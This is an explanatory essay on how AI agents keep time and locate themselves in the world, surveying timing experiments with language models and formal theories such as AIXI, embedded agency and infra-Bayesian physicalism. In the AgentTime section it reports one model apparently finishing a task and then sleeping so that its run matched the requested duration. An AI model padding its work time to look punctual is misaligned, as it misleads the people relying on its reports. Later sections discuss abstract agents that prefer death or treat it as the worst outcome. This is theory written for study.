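An agent that can choose how long to think has to weigh the benefit of thinking longer against what it will miss in the meantime. Language models, which write text in short pieces called tokens, often write a long chain of reasoning before they act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to play versions of two video games: Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road, and Snake, in which the player steers a snake that never stops moving. They measured time in tokens, so with an interval of 50, the game moved on after every 50 tokens, whether or not the model had produced an action.

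The table gives the average reward in Snake, on the kinds of task used in training, after each successive part of the method was added.

| Training | Interval of 200 | Interval of 100 | Interval of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game doesn't wait | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New game states appear while the model reasons | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
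| The interval shrinks gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The full method scored 0.89, 0.73 and 0.60 on a type of task not used in training. A model trained to act without reasoning was almost unaffected by the interval but did worse overall.

The new game states in the third row are like the tick that Halpern added to Bob's local state. They give the model the snake's position and also show that time has passed. Without them, the model can finish a line of reasoning about a position that no longer exists. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use a clock in its input, but it doesn't test whether the model could keep track of the time if the ticks stopped.

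Better reasoning can also take so long that it does more harm than good. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a multiplayer shooting game that kept running while the models were thinking. The delay made all five do worse when they had to cooperate. When they competed, it sometimes hurt the stronger models enough to narrow the gap between models. Putting one controller in charge of the whole team could improve coordination, but the extra delay could cancel the benefit.

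### Ovens without timers

We have to remove every clock from an agent's surroundings to find out whether it keeps time itself. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) does this in a small kitchen. The agent puts an onion in an oven, which starts a hidden timer, and later collects the soup and delivers it for a reward of 1. The paper compares a network with no memory, which responds only to what it sees at each step, with two types of recurrent network, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

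In the simplest task, the soup was ready after a fixed time of 4 to 24 steps. Trying the oven too early carried no penalty, so an agent could do well without any sense of time by trying it at every step. The network without memory did roughly that. The larger recurrent networks waited before they began trying the oven continuously, and they waited longer when the timer was longer.

The networks might have done this with an internal count or by using their movements as one, for example by always walking up and down six times. To find out which, Pednekar and colleagues counted how many different action sequences each network used while waiting. The larger recurrent networks used many, which the researchers take as a sign of internal timing. This is rather weak evidence, because the sequences came from different starting positions. A network that walked up and down from one position and left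 and right from another would have two sequences, but it could be counting with its movements in both. The researchers did not examine the networks' internal activity, which might have settled the question.

Another task required the agent to measure time. An oven ran for either a short or a long period before showing that the soup was ready, and the agent had to deliver the soup to one counter after short periods and another after long ones. Of the runs that learned to deliver soup at all, 75 to 100 per cent of those with the larger recurrent networks learned to choose the right counter, compared with 8 per cent of those with the network without memory. The successful networks also sorted periods not used in training, and chose the "long" counter more often as the period increased.

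The networks can keep time, but they do it differently from people. In similar experiments, the period at which people are equally likely to answer "short" or "long" follows the arithmetic mean of the two examples, whereas for the networks it followed the geometric mean. With examples of 2 and 32 steps, the arithmetic mean is 17 and the geometric mean is 8. The networks' errors also lacked some of the regularities found in human timing.

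The hardest version had several ovens, each with its own short or long period. The ovens all started together in one variant, while in the other the agent started one and the environment started the rest at random moments. Pednekar and colleagues trained 48 networks on each variant, adding an oven whenever a network had mastered the previous stage.

| | Ovens start together | Ovens start separately |
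| --- | --- | --- |
| Mastered two ovens | 90% | 44% |
| Mastered three ovens | 56% | None |

More than half of the networks in the right-hand column never reached the three-oven stage, and none of the 21 that did mastered it within the training budget. A plausible reason is that when ovens start at different times, the agent needs a count for each oven, or one count and a memory of what it was when each oven started. Ovens that start together need only one count, since the same time has passed for all of them. The networks also judged the oven they had started themselves more accurately than the others.

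All these periods are measured in steps, and the networks received a new input at every step. They had therefore learned to keep a local clock that counts interactions rather than seconds.

### Waiting for a computer

When a language-model agent starts a job on another machine and has to decide when to check on it, seconds matter. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on three simulated jobs, which took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. A model could pause for any number of seconds or check whether the job was done. Its score was the number of checks multiplied by *e*ˣ, where *x* is the delay in noticing that the job had finished, as a fraction of the job's length. Lower scores were better, and the best possible score was 1.

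After each attempt, the model received a summary of how many checks it had made and how long it had taken. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long pauses and shortened them over 12 rounds, while GPT-5.1 chose good pauses from the start. But the prompt had advised the models to begin cautiously and then reduce the delay, so the apparent learning may partly have been instruction-following.

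The fourth model, Qwen3-Next, did nearly as well by always pausing for 60 seconds. For jobs of exactly average length, this gives scores of 2.04, 1.40 and 1.10. The formula penalises long waits only lightly, since a second check doubles the score, while a single check has to come 69 per cent late to do the same. A good score therefore does not by itself show that a model has estimated how long a job takes. Even the models that adjusted their pauses did not have to track the passing seconds, because the computer's clock timed the pause.

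### How long did that take?

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, explains that a language model has trouble timing its own work because it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it writes, even if it has learned from its training data how long tasks take people and its prompt includes the current time. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on one machine and 20 on another, with no difference in the text. On 68 short tasks, GPT-5's typical forecast of its own working time was about six times too long. When asked afterwards about tasks that had taken 8 seconds, GPT-4o estimated 42.

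*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on 222 tasks. The models could use tools, including a clock. Their forecasts were still mostly too long, on average by a factor of about 3 for Sol but only 1.3 or 1.4 for the other two.

The researchers also asked the models to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable in 4 per cent. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable generally stopped when the task was done, so its result partly reflects how it responds to such requests, not only whether it can tell the time. An agent must also check a clock to benefit from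 it. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. In 14 of 158 runs whose transcripts could be classified, Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept, so some of its punctuality came from idling.

In one test, each model had to estimate how long a finished piece of work had taken. With its full transcript available, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps, other explicit signs of time and the models' hidden reasoning from the transcripts, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Astra's and Fable's to about 2.6. The accurate estimates had therefore depended mostly on information in the transcript.

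The errors were smaller on longer practical tasks, at 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable. The models could have estimated the time from the amount of work visible in the transcript, without an inner sense of duration. In an earlier trial with Anthropic's software, the number of events visible in a transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with the running time.

A model can also overlook time that passes between messages, when it isn't running. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which they had to decide whether to look something up again. The models often ignored how much time had passed, and either relied on stale information or repeated a search needlessly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that such failures persisted when the models had timestamps.

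### What year does the model think it is?

Many language models get the date from a line that software automatically adds to their instructions. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this line and gave six models test questions whose answers don't depend on the date. Switching between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether the answer was correct for a median of 6.6 per cent of questions. Moving the date by one day did so for 4.3 per cent. Overall scores changed much less, because most of the changes cancelled out. The date clearly affects these models' answers, but here it acts as a disturbance because it is irrelevant to the questions.

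Changing a model's internal activity directly gives stronger evidence of an internal representation. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and observed whether they continued in the past tense or in the present or future. A model's implied current year is the year at which the past tense stops being the more likely choice. Across 13 models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, it was on average within 10 months of the end of their training data.

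In one model, OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction of internal activity that controls this choice. When they copied the activity along that direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the tense changed to match. The same method failed in an untrained network. This shows that the model represents whether a year is past and uses that representation, which the kitchen experiments could not show for elapsed time. But the representation compares the year in the sentence with a present fixed by training, so it doesn't track the passage of time.

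The year a model states when asked can differ from the year its choice of tense implies. van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent internal pathway behind the stated year, which was much easier to change than the choice of tense. They trained a smaller model, OLMo2-1B, to read the current year from its instructions, then tested it on every year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its choice of tense matched that year in only 1.7 per cent of cases. For example, when the instructions say it is 1988, the model answers "1988" but still treats 2005 as the past. The best of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, always stated the right year and matched it in tense about half the time.

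## How does an agent that models the whole world find itself in it?

The trained agents above each know about a small part of the world. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, has unlimited computing power and considers every world that a computer program could simulate.

AIXI takes turns with its environment. At step *t* it sends an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment ν is a program, possibly with random steps, that gives probabilities for the percepts once the actions are known. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of all such environments:

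ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(ν)) · ν(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) over all ν.

Here *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so every extra bit halves an environment's weight. The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment predicts, from the actions, which it takes as input. AIXI chooses the action that maximises its expected total reward given the history so far, assuming it will choose the same way at every later step.

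Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them credences of 0.8 and 0.2. In the first, pressing a button brings a reward of 1 and pulling a lever brings nothing. In the second, the lever brings 3 and the button nothing. Either action would reveal which program is right, so AIXI compares the immediate rewards. The expected reward is 0.8 for the button and 0.6 for the lever, so AIXI presses the button.

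### A clock made of percepts

AIXI tracks time only by the length of its history. A program in the mixture may run for any amount of time before it produces the next percept, and its weight depends on the length of its code, not on its running time. If someone switches off AIXI's camera for a month between two percepts, AIXI can detect the gap only if the next percept looks different, for example because it shows a calendar. The definition also treats AIXI's deliberation as taking no time. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that a real machine built to this definition would compute forever and never act.

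In Halpern's terms, AIXI has perfect recall and always knows its step number, so it can update by ordinary conditionalization. It avoids Maria's trouble with Thursday and Friday because its hypotheses concern claims such as "the calendar in percept 4,001 shows Friday", which don't become true or false as time passes.

AIXI also does not have to treat its own location as a separate question. Suppose a world contains two similar robots in different rooms, like Lewis's two gods. Two programs can simulate this world with the same laws and history, one printing the first robot's camera record and the other printing the second's. The programs differ only in the lines that select the output, which identify one robot as the marker in a centred world does. AIXI treats the two programs like any other pair of rival environments.

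### What cannot happen to AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter her brain. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts such agents with embedded ones, which are smaller than their world and made of similar parts. A large enough world may contain several copies of an embedded agent, in which case there is no single place where its percepts come in and its actions go out.

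If AIXI were in the position of the woman whose kitchen a machine copies, it could consider one program that outputs the original's experiences throughout and another that switches to the copy's on Saturday. It would probably favour the first, since the switch takes extra code, and this agrees with Schwarz's verdict. But both programs include the other woman only as part of the environment, and AIXI cannot represent the possibility that the same computation makes the choices in both kitchens.

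AIXI can represent a pause in its own operation only as a jump in the outside world. Changes to AIXI itself are a bigger problem, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into the irradiated room, because each time it would plan to behave properly once inside.

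Critics have sometimes overstated AIXI's inability to understand the effects of its own computation. Nate Soares imagined a box of prizes that destroys itself if it detects heat from an agent thinking hard, and argued that AIXI could not understand the danger. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI would learn the connection between its computation and the danger if it controlled which computations its hardware ran, since the heat has effects it can observe. The difficulty is real only if the heat also changes what the agent does.

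### When the history ends

AIXI can at least represent the end of its history, since the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. This happens because some programs in the mixture print percepts for a while and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so they can't all be filtered out.

One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance of death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, proves that the missing probability makes a reward-maximising agent behave as if it might enter a state in which every reward is 0. The agent's definition doesn't specify this 0, but it matters a great deal, because the agent will prefer to die if all the rewards it can get while alive are negative.

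In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter argued in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, but the history may well continue. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations, and values its policy by the worst of them. It calculates this value with the Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the two interpretations give every policy the same value.

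They can differ otherwise. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time the history has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end is death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.

If the end of the history represents ignorance about what follows, the agent can count on at least 1 at every step, because this environment has no lower reward. That contributes 1 to the value of always taking action 2. The agent also gets an extra 1 at each step the history reaches, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The total is 4/3, so the risky action is now better. The agent could not learn from its percepts which interpretation is right, since the question concerns what happens after they stop.

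Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One technical advantage of the Choquet version is that, for suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate a policy's value from below, which isn't always possible when the missing probability is treated as a chance of death.

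### The price of a position

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) uses separate programs for two tasks that each of AIXI's programs combines. One program, *q*, generates the entire history of a universe. The other, *s*, extracts one observer's experience from that history as a string of bits that grows with time. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's record so far, Hutter recommends the one with the smallest total length, Length(*q*) + Length(*s*).

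Without the second term, the best theory would be useless. A very short program can write out 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on in one endless string, which contains every finite string of bits. If our universe has a finite description, the string contains it. But we would have to give the description itself to say where it is, so the theory predicts nothing until we add what it was supposed to explain.

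For ordinary theories, specifying an observer's position takes a modest number of bits. Picking one item out of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. If the record could have begun at any of a million moments, picking the right one adds about 20 bits.

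Suppose theory A takes 500 bits and has one observer at one moment. Theory B takes 490 bits but has a million observer-moments, one of which fits the record. Specifying that moment's position takes another 20 bits, so B needs 510 bits in total, and A has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times B's weight. If B's laws took 470 bits, B would have 1,024 times A's weight. Simpler laws can therefore make up for the extra bits needed to locate an observer in a larger world. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would take around 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that, so another 111 bits would add little to its length.

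Oddly, specifying a position still adds 20 bits when all million moments in theory B fit the record. The shortest pair of theory and position is still 510 bits long, but there are now about a million such pairs. Hutter mentions the alternative of keeping every consistent theory and weighting each by its length. The million pairs together then have the weight of a single 490-bit theory, so the 20 bits no longer count against theory B. A theory is instead penalized according to the proportion of its observers whose experience differs from ours.

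The result also depends on what we number. In Sleeping Beauty's case, we give the heads world and the tails world equal weight. If we number wakings, we need no bits to identify the single waking in heads and one bit to identify each of the two in tails. The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. If we number days, every waking needs one bit. All three have weight 1/4, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Hutter allows both methods for people, whom we can identify by a number in a list of observers or by coordinates in space and time. His principle therefore doesn't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders.

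Code lengths also depend on the programming language, and can differ between two languages by up to the length of a program that translates one into the other. In a language with a built-in command for "the third planet of the Sun", specifying our position would take almost no code. Hutter says such details typically don't affect the conclusions. This is reasonable when two theories predict different things, since a long enough record will outweigh any fixed difference in code length. But if two pairs predict the same record forever, no evidence can separate them, and their relative weights will always depend on the language. A difference of 20 bits is also small compared with the length of most translation programs.

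### Rules that connect a world to its observer

We can number people only if we can already find them. A simulation of physics produces particles or fields, and *s* has to turn these into the signals of a particular optic nerve. Hutter sets perception aside when calculating the 111 bits, so that figure excludes most of this conversion.

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* proposes giving the agent explicit beliefs about how its perceptions relate to the physical world. Its toy example is a program that sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow and has to predict the next colour. A physical hypothesis describes the world, including the program's own hardware. A bridge hypothesis links that description to what the program sees, for instance by pairing a certain state of the sensor with seeing cyan. The agent can then consider its own computations as processes in the world, and revise its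 beliefs about the bridge as well as the physics.

However, someone has to decide which parts of a hypothesis count as physics and which count as the bridge. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that we might penalize the complexity of one part too heavily relative to the other. A scheme that suits one kind of brain could also fail if that brain acquired new hardware, such as a larger visual cortex.

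Bridges may also be complex. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think a bridge would probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. An agent that only makes predictions can learn a thousand-bit bridge with about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, which is a small amount over a lifetime, but Kosoy and Appel argue that learning can be much slower for an agent that has to act. If a reward lies behind a password of 20 binary digits, for example, the agent may need about a million attempts to find the password.

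They raise a second problem, which more data may not fix. "All the pixels go black" is a simple event in terms of percepts, so a program in which the world behaves differently after that event is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. AIXI should therefore be quite unsure what would happen if someone threw a towel over its camera. In terms of physics, a towel on a camera is a complicated and unimportant event that gives no reason to expect the laws of physics to change.

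### Agents that predict their own actions

A less drastic repair keeps the numbered exchange of actions and percepts but has the agent predict both. Wyeth and Hutter's April 2025 paper on embeddedness failures analyses the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. This agent applies the universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Its own actions become evidence, because hypotheses that predicted them gain weight.

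Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail in a trivial environment, where each percept copies the preceding action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept doesn't converge to 1, and its probability for the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to 0. Ordinary AIXI always gives that sequence at least the fixed prior weight of the copying environment. Joint AIXI can fail because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture, so the mixture may not contain one that predicts them well.

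In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence of actions itself. Their partial remedy is to rescale the agent's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The agent then eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in the mixture, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts never stop. It is an open question whether this result extends to environments with chance events.

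Wyeth's July 2025 proposal removes the mismatch by adding a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random where a fixed answer would cause a contradiction. The agent's hypotheses can then include its own behaviour. The agent plans one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it, and predicts its later actions from experience.

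This agent can learn that it misbehaves after entering the radioactive room, and stay out. But it may also distrust itself without cause. Suppose it can stay where it is, worth 0.9, or swim to a better island, worth 1. Drowning is worth 0. The agent knows how to swim, but once in the water it could choose to sink. It will jump in only if it is more than 90% confident that it will then choose to swim, and if it never jumps, it may never find out whether it would. AIXI, by contrast, plans to jump and then swim.

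Wyeth offered a theorem to limit this problem, but its proof has a gap. The theorem was that, in a deterministic environment, an agent would act almost optimally if it started out confident enough that it would keep following this rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to groups of agents. Each agent has credences over "universes", which describe its own behaviour, its environment and any other agents in it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share much of their code. The agent therefore starts out expecting that others may resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects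 the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, the agents' play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is approximately optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with the others'. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. These agents can recognise others like themselves, which AIXI cannot do in the same way. But each still has a single history of its own percepts and actions. If someone copied an agent halfway through its life, the model would need a rule for which history continues the old one.

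### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring give up this separate history in two stages. First, they move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment determines what the next version is. The environment can therefore damage or rewrite the agent, but an outside machine still runs the agent's code instantly.

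In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ the contents of its part of the world at time *t*. The value of a sequence so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = the sum of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · *u*(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)] over all πₜ,

where ρ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, *u* is utility and γₜ is the weight of time *t*. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. The definition needs no limit on thinking time, since the world determines how much the agent can compute between one moment and the next.

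Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, so pausing, copying or damaging it is an ordinary event on the grid. Utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Other patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect and avoid these patterns.

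Only the programmers, who are outside the grid, have a privileged viewpoint. Their choice of π₁ is the only real choice in this framework, and after that the boundary between agent and world may disappear. They also need to know ρ, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework contains no method for learning it from observations. Wyeth and Hutter think that the framework assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. The framework also doesn't explain how the agent could find its own position, since the definition doesn't describe the situation from the agent's side.

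An embedded agent that does reason about its future versions can fail in a different way, by putting off an important task forever. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes a logical model by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in which a naive approach leads to this procrastination.

### Which programs does the world run?

In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent looks for its own program instead of its body. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines from this belief which programs the world is running. The idea is that if the world is running a program, its physical state should depend on the program's output.

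Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a certain lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the output were 1 and 0.2 if it were 0. The total variation distance between these two cases is 0.7, so under the bridge transform the probability that the world is not running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, that probability could be as high as 1.

This works only if the agent is uncertain about the output. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running. Infra-Bayesianism replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and has the agent prepare for the worst one.

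To find itself, the agent works out which histories of actions and observations the world runs the agent's code on. There may be none, one or many. The agent doesn't need to know its coordinates. If it cares only about whether it sees a red room, it doesn't matter where the copy that sees the room is. The hypotheses describe physics without reference to the agent's camera, so they need no bridge rules, and covering the camera with a towel gives the agent no reason to expect new laws of physics.

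The agent can also ask why it exists, a question that makes no sense for AIXI. A theory that makes the agent's existence likely has more influence on its choice of policy. A theory with so many copies of the agent that every history happens somewhere has little influence, because every history happens whatever the agent does. Hutter's penalty for specifying the agent's position also counts against such theories, but here the penalty comes from how little the agent's choice matters if they are true.

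The main objection is to a condition that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Their mathematics can show that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't, since a closer look at the physics might always reveal more computations. As a result, the agent must never prefer that the world run fewer programs. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome and an extra copy can never make things worse, however miserable its life. Many people would reject this conclusion, and Kosoy and Appel consider several responses, including accepting it and changing the formalism. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that remove the requirement.

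### Leaving position to the policy

Advocates of updateless decision theory would say that the agent does not need a credence about its position. They would have it choose the policy that is best ex ante, counting the effects of every copy that follows that policy. The agent then needs no penalty for picking out one copy, although the weights of whole worlds still depend on the programming language.

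Kosoy and Appel accept much of this but limit it. An agent responsible for everything its code does anywhere would also be responsible for copies that someone has started with false memories. It couldn't rely on its memory, so it couldn't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its action after a given history only if the world has really run its code at each earlier stage of that history.

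The best policy also depends on how the agent counts its copies' rewards, just as Beauty's best bet depended on whether the bet paid at every waking or once per experiment. An agent that adds up its copies' rewards bets like a thirder, whatever it believes about its position. An agent that cares only about its best-off copy, as in Kosoy and Appel's definition for selfish agents, gains nothing from extra copies that all guess alike, so it bets like a halfer.

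But an agent may want to know what it will see next. If one of its copies is about to see red and another green, the agent can't work out from the best policy how likely it is to see red. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a physical hypothesis may need a supplementary theory to predict which copy's experience the agent will have. They leave that theory to future work.
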